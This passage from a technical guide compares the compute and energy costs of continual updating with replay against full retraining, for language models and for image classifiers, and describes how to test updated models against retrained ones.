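The continual run with replay, which used 440 billion tokens, almost matched the seven retrained models on older crawls and did better on current and later ones. Without replay, the model was best on current text but forgot a lot of what it had learned earlier. All the methods did much worse on later crawls, which they could not have trained on.

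Part of the continual model's lead on current text comes from its more frequent updates. Li and colleagues compared it with the latest retrained model available at each test date, which was roughly a year old at about half of the dates. The continual model had just been updated at every date.

### What the 2.6-fold saving depends on

Li and colleagues report that the seven retrained models needed 2.6 times as much computation as the continual run (1.16 trillion tokens against 440 billion). This ratio depends on how often the developer would otherwise have retrained.

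The number of tokens for each retrained model rises evenly from 110 billion at the first crawl to 220 billion at the last, an average of 165 billion. K retrainings spaced evenly over the whole period, including both ends, therefore use about 165 × K billion tokens. For seven models this gives 1.155 trillion, very close to the published total. The table applies the same calculation to other schedules.

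| Retraining schedule | Models trained | Tokens (billions) | Compared with the 440-billion-token continual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 220 | 0.5 times |
| At the start and the end | 2 | 330 | 0.75 times |
| About every two years | 7 | 1,160 | 2.6 times |
| About once a year | 12 | 1,980 | 4.5 times |
| After every crawl | 114 | 18,810 | 43 times |

Retraining is the better choice for a developer who needs a current model only once. It uses half as many tokens as the whole continual run, and the retrained model scores higher on general tests. With evenly spaced releases, the continual run starts to save tokens at the third. A 43-fold saving applies only to a developer who would otherwise retrain after every crawl, which few would do with a large model.

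A developer who already has an up-to-date model from a continual run needs only 2.9 billion tokens for the next update, about a seventy-fifth of the 220 billion for the last retraining. Companies that build on an existing base model also avoid the initial training, though they usually make one large update instead of many small ones.

The ratio also depends on how long each model trains. The last retrained model was trained on 220 billion tokens, while the continual run had processed 440 billion by the same date. Doubling the length of all seven retrainings would raise their total to about 2.3 trillion tokens and the ratio to 5.3. But the longer retrainings would probably produce better models, which the continual run might not match. Li and colleagues did not test this.

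A continual run with the same 220 billion tokens as the last retrained model used 5.3 times fewer tokens than the seven retrained models together, but it had higher perplexity than they did on older, current and later crawls. The 2.6-fold saving comes from a continual run given twice as many tokens to make up the difference.

These ratios compare token counts, and Li and colleagues did not measure energy. They report that the continual updates took about 1,500 H100 GPU-hours for 110 billion tokens and 4,500 for 330 billion, so computing time rose in proportion to tokens. At the same rate, the whole 440-billion-token run would take about 6,000 GPU-hours and the seven retrained models about 15,800. If the chips drew the same average power in both cases, the energy ratio would also be about 2.6.

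Token counts can understate the computing time that other methods need. Li and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, and a method that penalizes changes in the model's outputs. Both took about 30% more computing time for the same number of tokens, and both were much less effective than replay at preventing forgetting. The token totals also exclude the team's preliminary tuning runs, and the whole study involved more than 150 experiments.

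### Where the continual model falls short

Li and colleagues also tested the final models on 22 general tasks, such as answering science questions and completing everyday scenarios. The continual run with half replay and a shrinking peak averaged 49.3, and the July 2024 retrained model averaged 50.6.

That gap covers most of the possible improvement. The initial model, trained only on the May 2013 crawl, scored 48.5. Eleven years of newer text added 2.1 points with full retraining and only 0.8 with the continual run. Half replay without the shrinking peak scored higher than the continual run, at 50.1, but it was slightly worse than the retrained models on older web pages, and no method was best at everything.

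Some of the gap between the updated and retrained models may come from starting with a model that learned from a single old crawl. When the team trained the 2013 model on all the later crawls mixed together, it reached 49.9. Mixing the crawls prevented forgetting caused by their order, but the model still did not match the retrained one.

Replay helped on some subjects and hurt on others. The next table again gives the percentage by which perplexity exceeded that of the July 2024 retrained model. Here the test text dates from about the same time as each model, and both continual runs used 440 billion tokens.

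| Test text | Continual, no replay | Continual, half replay and shrinking peak | Seven retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed Wikipedia passages | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 4.6% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Answers to mathematics questions | 3.0% | −1.9% | −2.8% |
| NumPy documentation | 7.3% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

PyTorch, a machine-learning library, was first released in 2016. Much of the replayed text is older than that, so replay reduced the amount of useful text in each update. On PyTorch, the continual run without replay did better than the retrained models, which also spent much of their training on old crawls. The results on Stack Overflow were similar.

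Mathematics changes slowly, and the older crawls contained more useful text about it. The same was true of NumPy, an older library for numerical computing. Replay helped in both cases, but the continual model still performed worse than the retrained ones. A developer who tested the update only on general web pages would miss these differences.

Li and colleagues also varied the share of replay in runs of 220 billion tokens, without the shrinking peak. The table shows the results for older and current crawls, and for PyTorch and mathematics text from about the same time as the model.

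| Share of old text | Older crawls | Current crawl | PyTorch | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 2.7% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% | −0.2% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 18.6% | −0.8% |

The first 10% of replay removed almost half of the excess perplexity on older crawls and hardly affected results on current text. Replay above 50% helped little more on older crawls and made the model clearly worse on current text and PyTorch. Li and colleagues suggest devoting about half of each update, or slightly more, to new text if the model must do reasonably well on every subject.

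### Letting the model determine the share

A fixed share of replay treats all old knowledge as equally fragile throughout the update. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, developed a method that adjusts the share during training. It gives every candidate passage a score:

score of a new passage = current loss − loss of a specialist model

score of an old passage = current loss − loss of the original model

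The specialist is a copy of the original model that has trained only on the new text. The score of a new passage therefore estimates how much the model still has to learn from it, while the score of an old passage measures how much the model has forgotten. At each step, the method draws twice as many passages as it needs, half of them old, and trains on those with the highest scores.

Before the update begins, the model has forgotten nothing, so every old passage scores zero and training starts almost entirely with new text. As the model learns the new text and starts to forget the old, more old passages score high. The share of replay rose to between 19% and 32% by the end of the runs.

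The method also replays the kinds of text that the model is forgetting fastest. When a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model learned German, the method replayed some types of web text up to 2.1 times as often as random selection would have. It replayed mathematics textbooks, which the model remembered well, less often.

On legal text, the same Nemotron model learned as much as it did with a fixed 10% share, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, which is 43% less forgetting. The table shows updates of three other models on German text. Qwen3.5 is a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

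| Model | Replay | Loss on German text | Increase in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 30 billion parameters | None | 1.812 | 0.437 |
| | Fixed 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 |
| | On demand | 1.805 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | None | 1.777 | 0.483 |
| | Fixed 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 |
| | On demand | 1.751 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | None | 1.793 | 0.419 |
| | Fixed 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 |
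| | On demand | 1.790 | 0.028 |

Replay on demand was clearly better than the fixed share for Nemotron. The results were close for the two Qwen models, and the fixed share led to slightly less forgetting on the smaller one. The main advantage of replay on demand is that the developer does not have to try several shares to find a good one. Scoring the passages takes extra computation, but a smaller model can choose them for a larger one, as a 4-billion-parameter model did for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table.

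The new text in these updates came to about 5 billion tokens, compared with about 20 trillion in the original training of the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Full retraining on both would give the old text about 4,000 times the weight of the new, whereas an update with 32% replay gives the old text less than half the weight of the new. Continued pretraining on a small specialist collection therefore favours the new subject much more strongly than full retraining would.

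### When replay helps with the new text

Replay can also improve a model's performance on the new domain. Kotha and Liang gave their 150-million-parameter models 4 million tokens of text from one domain and fixed total training at 4 billion tokens. Mixing general web text into the final stage lowered the loss on the new domain. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction-following text, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code to reach the same loss.

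The best share of replay depended on the domain. The models tolerated less replay when learning code, which the general web text excluded, than when learning mathematics or following instructions. Replay also stopped helping with code if the initial training had already included three quarters of the code.

Kotha and Liang found smaller gains in Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on a web-navigation test and by 2% on questions in Basque. The Basque update used only 200 million tokens, so the extra training steps required little computation. For an update with trillions of new tokens, the same share of replay would require a large amount of computation.

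### Which old text to keep

The choice of old passages to replay can matter as much as their number. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a test on a model that had learned biographies of many people, comparing replay of one biography of every person with replay of two biographies of half of them. The amount of replayed text was about the same, but the model forgot noticeably less when the replay covered everyone. A developer who can keep only a small archive should therefore prefer a wide range of facts to several versions of the same ones.

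Many developers build on models whose training text is secret, which is usually a bigger obstacle to replay than storing the archive. Chen and colleagues judge replay competitive for continued pretraining despite the storage it needs, but for later fine-tuning they favour methods that add small trainable parts.

Thede and colleagues faced this problem with Qwen3.5, so they replayed text from Nemotron's training data instead. This limited the increase in loss on general text about as well as before, but it preserved scores on question-answering tests less reliably, probably because the replacement text did not match what the Qwen models had originally learned.

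A model can also produce its own replay text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested this on a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and then trained on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replay text generated by the original model was sufficient to replace the real pretraining text. The experiment was very small, and generating the text takes computation that replaying stored text does not.

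## Updating an image classifier and measuring the energy

Studies of continued pretraining mostly report token counts, so readers have to infer the energy savings. Image classifiers are small enough to update on a single desktop computer, and several teams have measured the energy use directly. Their usual test is the hardest version of the digit experiment described earlier, in which the classifier learns new categories in batches, called tasks, and must then tell all the categories apart.

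Most recent studies start from a vision transformer already pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It outputs a list of numbers, called features, that describes the image. A small final layer, the classifier, uses the features to assign the image to a category.

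### How each kind of method spends energy

One unit of work is one forward pass of one image through the network. Training every weight takes about three units each time the network processes an image, as it does for each token in a language model. Developers usually train for many epochs, or rounds through the data. Fine-tuning here means training the whole pretrained network on only the new images, so 20 epochs take about 60 units per image.

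iCaRL is a replay method that stores some images from each category. It also runs every image through a copy of the previous model and penalises the new model if its outputs move away from the copy's. This adds a forward pass, so each image takes about 80 units over 20 epochs, and the stored images take as much as the new ones. MEMO also stores images, but it freezes the early layers and trains a new copy of the final layers for each task. It needs less computation per image during training, but the network grows with every task.

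L2P and CODA-Prompt freeze the whole network and train only prompts, which are short sequences of numbers that the network processes alongside the patches. Each image goes through the network twice. The first pass has no prompts and produces a query, which L2P uses to choose five prompts from a pool of ten and CODA-Prompt uses to blend 100 prompt components. The second pass includes the prompts and produces the prediction, and a backward pass then adjusts the prompts.

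Training so few numbers might be expected to take little energy. *One-stage Prompt-based Continual Learning* (2024) shows why it does not:

ordinary training = 1 forward + 2 backward = 3 units

prompt training = 1 query + 1 forward + 1 backward = 3 units

In each layer, an ordinary backward pass sends the error back to the previous layer and calculates the changes to the layer's own weights. These two steps take similar amounts of computation. Freezing the weights removes the second step, but the error still has to travel back to the prompts, which enter the network near its input. The query pass then uses up the computation that freezing saved.

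SimpleCIL does no training. It runs each new image through the frozen network once, averages the features of each category and uses the averages as the classifier's weights. This takes one unit per image instead of 60.

RanPAC adapts the network during the first task by training about a million weights in small added layers, and then freezes everything. It multiplies the features by a large, fixed random matrix to produce a longer list of features, which makes the categories easier to separate. It then calculates the classifier directly:

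classifier weights = (G + λI)⁻¹ C

G, the Gram matrix, holds the product of every pair of features, summed over all the images so far. C holds the sum of the features for each category, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Since G and C are sums, the developer can add new images to them without keeping the old ones, and the resulting classifier is the same as if all the images had arrived together. Updating it therefore causes no forgetting, but the features stop improving after the first task.

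### Energy measured on a pretrained vision transformer

In *How green is continual learning, really?*, Tomaso Trinci and colleagues at the University of Florence measured the energy use of all these methods. Every method started from the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which has about 80 million parameters. The methods that involve training ran for 20 epochs per task, and the two replay methods stored 20 images per category. The team also tested DualPrompt, another prompt method, and EASE, which trains a separate adapter for each task.

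The researchers used three datasets:

- CIFAR-100 has 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories, which the model learned in ten tasks.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 categories, including cartoons, graffiti and origami. The model learned them in either 10 or 20 tasks.
- DN4IL has 85,000 images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches, with one style per task. It tests how well the methods cope with large changes in the images.

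For comparison, the team repeated joint training at every task, starting from the pretrained network. The energy figures are totals over all the tasks. CodeCarbon measured the energy used by the graphics card and processor and estimated that used by the memory. The graphics card accounted for about 79% of the total.

| Energy used in training (kWh) | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | DN4IL, 6 styles |
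|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 5.80 | 2.88 | 5.53 | 4.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| iCaRL | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| MEMO | 0.77 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| L2P | 1.26 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.68 |
| DualPrompt | 1.16 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.55 |
| CODA-Prompt | 1.48 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.96 |
| EASE | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| SimpleCIL | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| RanPAC | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

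| Accuracy after the last task (%) | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | DN4IL, 6 styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 92.45 | 85.22 | 82.67 | 76.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.09 | 56.68 | 48.98 | 30.68 |
| iCaRL | 80.55 | 69.72 | 66.00 | 66.25 |
| MEMO | 78.90 | 67.82 | 64.58 | 62.37 |
| L2P | 84.78 | 73.47 | 70.87 | 40.37 |
| DualPrompt | 83.18 | 69.58 | 67.35 | 37.78 |
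| CODA-Prompt | 85.73 | 75.42 | 71.45 | 41.02 |
| EASE | 87.11 | 76.08 | 72.50 | 50.74 |
| SimpleCIL | 76.12 | 61.35 | 61.35 | 57.99 |
| RanPAC | 90.69 | 78.07 | 77.48 | 67.85 |

On CIFAR-100, RanPAC used 98% less energy than joint training and was 1.8 points less accurate. On ImageNet-R split into 20 tasks, it used 99% less energy and was 5.2 points less accurate. RanPAC was the most accurate continual-learning method on every dataset.

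On CIFAR-100, the prompt methods used 8 to 38% more energy than fine-tuning, even though they train far fewer weights. L2P trains fewer than 100,000 and CODA-Prompt about 3 million, compared with 80 million for fine-tuning. The number of trainable weights is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a method uses. The extra energy was not wasted, because the prompt methods raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points over fine-tuning.

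Counting forward passes predicts most of these results well. The formula for a growing archive predicts that joint training uses 5.5 times as much energy as fine-tuning over 10 equal tasks and 10.5 times as much over 20. The measured ratios on ImageNet-R were 5.5 and about 10. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, the predicted energy was 1.54 times that of fine-tuning, and the measured energy was 1.50 times. A developer can therefore estimate the energy of a planned update from a short trial run and the number of images and epochs.

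Splitting the same images into more tasks raises the energy used by replay. iCaRL replays its whole store of images at every task, so on ImageNet-R, one epoch of each task adds up to 18,000 replayed images over 10 tasks and 38,000 over 20. Its energy use rose from 1.15 kWh with 10 tasks to 1.76 kWh with 20. The energy used by methods that store no images hardly changed.

### What the savings are compared with

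As with language models, the saving shrinks if the developer needs only the final model. Scaled down from the CIFAR-100 total, the energy for training once on all the images would be about 1.05 kWh, less than any of the prompt methods used. RanPAC would still save about 89%.

Joint training on ImageNet-R scored 2.6 points lower when the images were split into 20 tasks rather than 10, although the model had seen the same images by the end. Differences of a point or two between methods may therefore be due to chance or training details.

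None of the totals include the energy used to pretrain the network. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that training ResNet-50, an older image network, on ImageNet took about 0.394 kWh per epoch, or 118 kWh for 300 epochs. That is 20 times as much as joint training used on CIFAR-100. Pretraining ViT-B/16 probably took more, because it is a larger network and learned from a larger version of ImageNet.

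Every method started from the same pretrained network, so leaving out pretraining changes the percentage of energy saved but not the number of kilowatt-hours. If pretraining took 118 kWh and the developer had to do it, RanPAC's saving on CIFAR-100 would be 5.68 of 124 kWh, or under 5%. A developer who downloads a free pretrained network can reasonably ignore the pretraining energy, since someone else has already used it and many projects use the same network.

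Without pretraining, a vision transformer does poorly on small datasets. *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (2026) compares seven networks trained on the same 10,000 images from ImageNet. ViT-B/16 used 3.026 kWh, the most of the seven, and its accuracy was low. EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network, used 0.457 kWh, and its top five predictions included the right category for 97% of images. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the choice of update method.

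CodeCarbon also tends to report too little energy. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared its estimates with readings from a meter at the wall socket for 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. The estimates were consistently too low, with errors of up to 40%, partly because CodeCarbon cannot measure losses in the power supply or the power used for cooling. Fischer tested only inference, but the missing components also draw power during training, so the true totals in the Florence study were probably higher. The large savings would remain, because similar errors in both measurements hardly change their ratio, but a gap of 10 or 20% between two methods is less certain.

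### Large changes in the images

The DN4IL results show the main weakness of frozen networks. RanPAC adapted its network only to the first style, clip art, and then classified the other five styles with the same features. It used 96% less energy than joint training but was 8.2 points less accurate. Trinci and colleagues write that the accuracy gap widens from 5 points on ImageNet-R in 10 tasks to 10 points on DN4IL, but the gaps in their tables are 7.2 and 8.2 points.

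The prompt methods did much worse, at around 40%, which was below even the 58% that SimpleCIL scored with untrained averages. iCaRL, which keeps training the whole network and replays images from earlier styles, reached 66.25%, almost as good as RanPAC, but used 13 times as much energy. If the new images differ greatly from the old ones, a developer may therefore have to choose between a less accurate model and the much larger energy use of joint training.

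*CIFNet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the network frozen and calculates the classifier directly, but saves memory by using the original features without RanPAC's random expansion. Because new categories can have many more examples than old ones, it stores a small set of old features, which take up less space than images, and uses them to balance the categories. It used up to 20 times less energy than methods that train over many epochs, with competitive accuracy. As with earlier work on frozen networks, the researchers warn that accuracy may suffer if the new images differ strongly from those used in pretraining.

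*Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that KLDA, another method with no trained weights, can match the accuracy of joint training. The DN4IL results suggest, however, that this depends on how well the pretrained features suit the new data.

### Combining energy and accuracy in one score

Trinci and colleagues rank the methods by the Energy NetScore:

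Ω = 20 × log₁₀(A² ÷ E^0.125)

The score combines accuracy (A, in percent) and energy use (E, in kilowatt-hours). On CIFAR-100, RanPAC scores 80.60 and joint training scores 76.73. Cutting energy use tenfold adds 2.5 points to the score, as much as raising accuracy from 70% to about 81%.

The exponents determine this exchange rate, but they aren't based on any estimate of what energy or errors cost. The Florence team took them from *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, in which Harun, Gallardo and colleagues chose 0.125 to avoid negative scores. The ranking can therefore conflict with a developer's needs. On ImageNet-R in 10 tasks, SimpleCIL scores slightly higher than joint training (76.51 against 76.07), although it classifies only 61% of images correctly, compared with 85% for joint training.

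The score also depends on relative rather than absolute energy savings, so halving energy use from 0.02 to 0.01 kWh adds as many points as halving it from 5.80 to 2.90 kWh. A developer with a minimum acceptable accuracy would do better to rule out the methods that miss it and then choose the remaining method that uses the least energy.

### Energy at inference and the break-even point

Some methods save energy in training but use more on every later request. A prompt method needs its query pass at inference too, which roughly doubles the energy per image. EASE runs each image through the network once per adapter, so its inference energy grows with the number of tasks. MEMO's also grows because it adds layers. RanPAC adds only a little for the random matrix, and SimpleCIL and iCaRL add nothing.

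The number of requests after which the extra inference energy cancels out the training saving is

break-even requests = (joint-training energy − method's training energy) ÷ extra energy per request

The energy of one request can be estimated from the Energy NetScore. When Trinci and colleagues added 10,000 requests after each of the ten ImageNet-R tasks, SimpleCIL's score fell by 2.5 points, which means its total energy rose about tenfold. Training had used about 0.01 kWh, so the 100,000 requests used about 0.09 kWh, or 0.9 watt-hours per thousand. Because the 0.01 kWh figure is rounded, the result could be off by about half. The table applies this estimate to the ImageNet-R test with 10 tasks.

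| Method | Training energy saved against joint training (kWh) | Extra forward passes per request | Break-even requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 2.49 | 9 | About 300,000 |
| CODA-Prompt | 2.17 | 1 | About 2.4 million |
| L2P | 2.26 | 1 | About 2.5 million |
| RanPAC | 2.81 | Far less than 1 | More than 10 million |
| SimpleCIL | 2.87 | 0 | Never |

The RanPAC figure comes from Trinci and colleagues. In their chart, the break-even points of all the methods range from about a hundred thousand to over ten million requests. A camera that checks one part per second on a production line would reach CODA-Prompt's break-even point in four weeks.

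For a model that keeps receiving updates, the number of requests between updates matters more than the total. By the tenth task, one joint training run on ImageNet-R uses about 0.52 kWh, and a CODA-Prompt update uses about 0.07 kWh. The 0.45 kWh saved equals the extra energy that CODA-Prompt uses to handle about 500,000 requests. If the model handles more than that before the next update, joint training uses less energy overall, and it is also more accurate.

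These numbers depend on the test conditions. Joint training uses more energy on a larger training set, so the break-even point comes later. The Florence team measured inference one image at a time. Fischer found that image classifiers use less energy per image when they process 16 images at once instead of four, so a service that groups its requests would probably also reach the break-even point later.

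### Prompt methods that use less energy

Several newer prompt methods reduce the duplicated work. The simplest change is to drop the separate query pass. *One-stage Prompt-based Continual Learning* does this by taking the query from partway through the main pass, which cuts training computation from three units to two. *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys* (2025) reports a similar saving, about a third of training time, because it uses the same features for the query and the prediction. However, its standard version still needs two stages at inference.

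Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving More with Less*, remove the extra pass at inference as well. Their method trains one small set of prompts for all the tasks, so it doesn't have to choose between prompts. It adds them to numbers already inside the network, so the input doesn't get longer. Each image takes about 16.8 billion operations, roughly the same as in the plain network. On ImageNet-R, the method reached 79.4% accuracy, against 73.2% for CODA-Prompt.

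Two passes at inference are still common, however. *GAP-Prompt* (2026) describes a method that stores fewer extra parameters than CODA-Prompt but needs about as much computation per request.

Few of these newer studies measure energy. *Critical Patch-Aware Sparse Prompting with Decoupled Training for Continual Learning* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2026) does, using a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, to run the training. The method uses the query pass to estimate which patches matter most and trains the prompts on about 60% of the patches. It then freezes the prompts and trains only the classifier on complete images, because the classifier will process complete images in use.

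CODA-Prompt used about 1.6 times as much training energy as the new method, with no significant difference in accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. C-Prompt, the most accurate method tested, used about 3.3 times as much energy as the new method and was two points more accurate on average. These savings apply only to training, because the new method still makes both passes at inference.

Training on small devices can take a long time even if it uses little energy. *MetaCLBench* (2025), which tests continual learning on such devices, reports that training a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 used 103 kilojoules (0.03 kWh) and took more than six hours.

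### Updating with more computation than training once

In 2023, Harun and colleagues compared methods that learn ImageNet's 1,000 categories in ten tasks of 100, using ResNet-18, a small image network, without outside pretraining. They counted the updates each method made after the first task, with one update being a forward and backward pass on one image. They took most of the figures from each method's original paper. The accuracy in the table is the share of test images whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses.

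| Method | Updates (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training once on everything | 115.31 | 89.08 |
| REMIND | 58.78 | 79.43 |
| iCaRL | 79.94 | 44.00 |
| End-to-End | 93.26 | 52.29 |
| BiC | 119.91 | 73.20 |
| WA | 133.23 | 81.10 |
| DER | 213.17 | 82.86 |

DER, which adds a new copy of the network for each task, needed almost twice as many updates as training once on everything and was still six points less accurate. The extra updates seem to come mainly from the number of epochs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the single run must have gone through them 90 times. DER's total corresponds to about 160 epochs on each task's new images plus 20,000 stored ones.

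The number of updates also understates DER's energy use, because its network ends up with ten times as many parameters and each update takes more computation. It probably overstates REMIND's energy use by comparison, since REMIND freezes the early layers and replays compressed features from the middle of the network.

The comparison with a single run is strict. A developer who trained a new model after every task, with 90 epochs each time, would need about 623 million updates for the same nine tasks. Compared with that, DER would save about two thirds of the updates and REMIND about 90%. Harun and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a continual-learning method report its computation relative to training once on all the data.

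### Alternating small updates with full retraining

In industrial projects, new parts arrive over months and the model has to keep working as they do. Chavan, Koch and colleagues studied this case at Fraunhofer IPK, a research institute in Berlin, in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Industrial Continual Learning Scenarios* (2023). They measured energy with a smart plug, which records the electricity used by the whole computer. The networks started from random weights, so the comparison is with full retraining after every task.

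The team tested four methods that store old images. PODNet penalises changes in the network's internal features, and POD-AANet is a more complex extension of it. DER is the method in Harun's comparison. FOSTER adds new parts for each task and then compresses them. The team first used 100 ImageNet categories, with 18 updates after the initial training.

They then used their own dataset, InVar-100, which has 20,800 images of 100 automotive, machine and robotics parts. Some show a part on a plain background, and others show it in someone's hand or among other objects. The model learned the parts in 13 updates and could store up to 8,000 images. The accuracy figures are averages over all the tasks.

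| Method | ImageNet subset: energy (kWh) | ImageNet subset: accuracy (%) | Industrial parts: energy (kWh) | Industrial parts: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining at every task | 33.29 | 83.7 | 17.5 | 93.9 |
| PODNet | 6.86 | 68.6 | 11.7 | 88.7 |
| FOSTER | 6.12 | 69.8 | 13.4 | 90.5 |
| DER | 15.08 | 72.4 | 15.0 | 86.7 |
| POD-AANet | 21.25 | 71.1 | 23.2 | 87.1 |

On the ImageNet subset, the methods used 36 to 82% less energy than full retraining but were 11 to 15 points less accurate. On the industrial parts, their accuracy was closer to that of full retraining, but they saved at most a third of the energy, and POD-AANet used 33% more energy than full retraining. The savings were smaller partly because the larger store let the early updates replay every old image. By the last task, FOSTER was still almost seven points less accurate than full retraining.

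Chavan and colleagues also counted arithmetic operations. By their count, PODNet needed 98% fewer than full retraining on the ImageNet subset, but the smart plug measured an energy saving of 79%. The number of images processed suggests a saving of about 88% if every run used the same number of epochs. The published operation count for full retraining therefore looks too high, and the plug readings are the better evidence.

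Of the four methods, PODNet and POD-AANet learn new parts well but forget old ones, and storing more images reduces the forgetting. DER and FOSTER generally remember old parts but learn new ones less well. Storing more images doesn't fix that, so the developer has to retrain on everything.

The researchers therefore tested a mixed schedule over 26 weeks, with small updates throughout and one training run on all the data halfway through. Over the whole period, the four methods on their own reached 58% to 72% of the accuracy of full retraining, and 67% to 80% with the extra run.

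The extra run increased the number of operations by about 30% for three of the methods but reduced it by 24% for DER, because it replaced DER's growing network with a compact one. The team reports only operations for this experiment, so the effect on energy use is uncertain. A rough calculation suggests it would be small. If the data arrived evenly, one full retraining after 13 weeks would take about 4% of the computation of 26 weekly retrainings.

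Chavan and colleagues recommend small updates with occasional full retraining, either at planned intervals or when accuracy falls below the level the project needs. The developer has to keep all the old images for the full retraining.

Keeping the old images can also reduce the energy used by the occasional large run. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) start from the existing model and train it on old and new images together. Such warm starts often give worse results than training from scratch, but at the October 2025 seminar Tuytelaars said that three changes overcame this: careful initialisation of the weights, regularisation (limits on how the weights can develop) and a better choice of images for each batch. Together they cut computing time by a factor of up to 2.7 on several image tasks, while matching or exceeding the accuracy of training from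 scratch. The researchers did not measure energy.

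## Checking that the cheaper update has not cost accuracy

An update that uses less energy than full retraining is a saving only if the updated model can replace the retrained one. A single accuracy score is not enough to check this, because an update can improve accuracy on new data while reducing it on old data, or preserve both but make the model harder to adapt next time.

### A fair test

The steps below follow the procedure Li and colleagues used in their eleven-year simulation of web crawls, and they also work for other kinds of model.

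1. Train a comparison model from random weights on all the data available at the date of the update.
2. Keep some data from every period out of training, and test both models on each period separately.
3. Test both models on a fixed set of general tasks that stays the same from one update to the next.
4. Choose the learning rate, the share of replay and other settings using only the first few updates.
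5. Run at least one method several times, to see how much the scores vary by chance.

The second step produces a grid of results, like this invented example with three yearly updates. Each number is the updated model's loss minus the loss of a model retrained on all three years, so a positive number means the updated model is worse. The subtraction corrects for some years being harder to predict than others.

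| Model updated to | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 | Tested on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 2025 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 2026 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Three averages summarise the grid:

- In-distribution performance is the average of the diagonal, where the test data match the model's date. Here it is 0.01.
- Backward transfer is the average below the diagonal, where the data are older than the model's last update. Here it is 0.043.
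- Forward transfer is the average above the diagonal, where the data are newer than the model. Here it is 0.097.

The columns show forgetting, with the loss on 2024 data rising from 0.02 to 0.06 as the updates continue. Forward transfer is nearly always positive because the retrained model has already seen the later years, so it is mainly useful for comparing two update methods. The averages can hide a trend. For a developer about to release the 2026 model, the bottom row matters most.

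The fourth step prevents developers from mistakenly tuning on future data. A developer who tries many settings on the whole sequence and reports the best result has used information that nobody has when making a real update. Li and colleagues tuned their methods on the first 10 of the 114 crawls. They also left out a standard quality filter because its developers had trained it on pages from all the years.

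The fifth step helps separate real gaps from chance variation. Across three runs of one method, scores on the 22 general tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The 1.3-point gap between the best method for web text and the retrained model is therefore much larger than chance would explain. The half-point gap for the method with half replay and an unchanged peak learning rate could more easily be due to chance.

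The comparison model needs a full retraining, so training one after every update would cancel out the saving. The developer can use less computation by running the whole test on a small model first. By the rule of thumb, a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes about 1% of the computation. Li and colleagues found that the update methods ranked similarly at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models forgot more, so a small test is likely to overstate how much a larger model would forget.

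### What to look for

Reusing a model can go wrong in at least four ways, and each shows up in a different part of the test.

| Problem | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | The loss on old data rises after updates |
| Warm-start gap | The model fits its training data perfectly but does worse on unseen data of the same kind |
| Loss of plasticity | The model learns the newest data less well than a fresh model would, and the gap grows over many updates |
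| Overtraining | The base model keeps improving, but it gets worse after fine-tuning |

Replay is the main remedy for forgetting, but a developer can keep every old example and still run into the other three problems.

### The warm-start gap

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, isolated the effect of the starting weights. They randomly split sets of small photographs in half, trained a network on the first half until it stopped improving, and then continued training it on both halves. They trained a second network on both halves from random weights. Drift could not explain a difference between the networks because both halves came from the same source, and the first, warm-started network kept access to the old images throughout.

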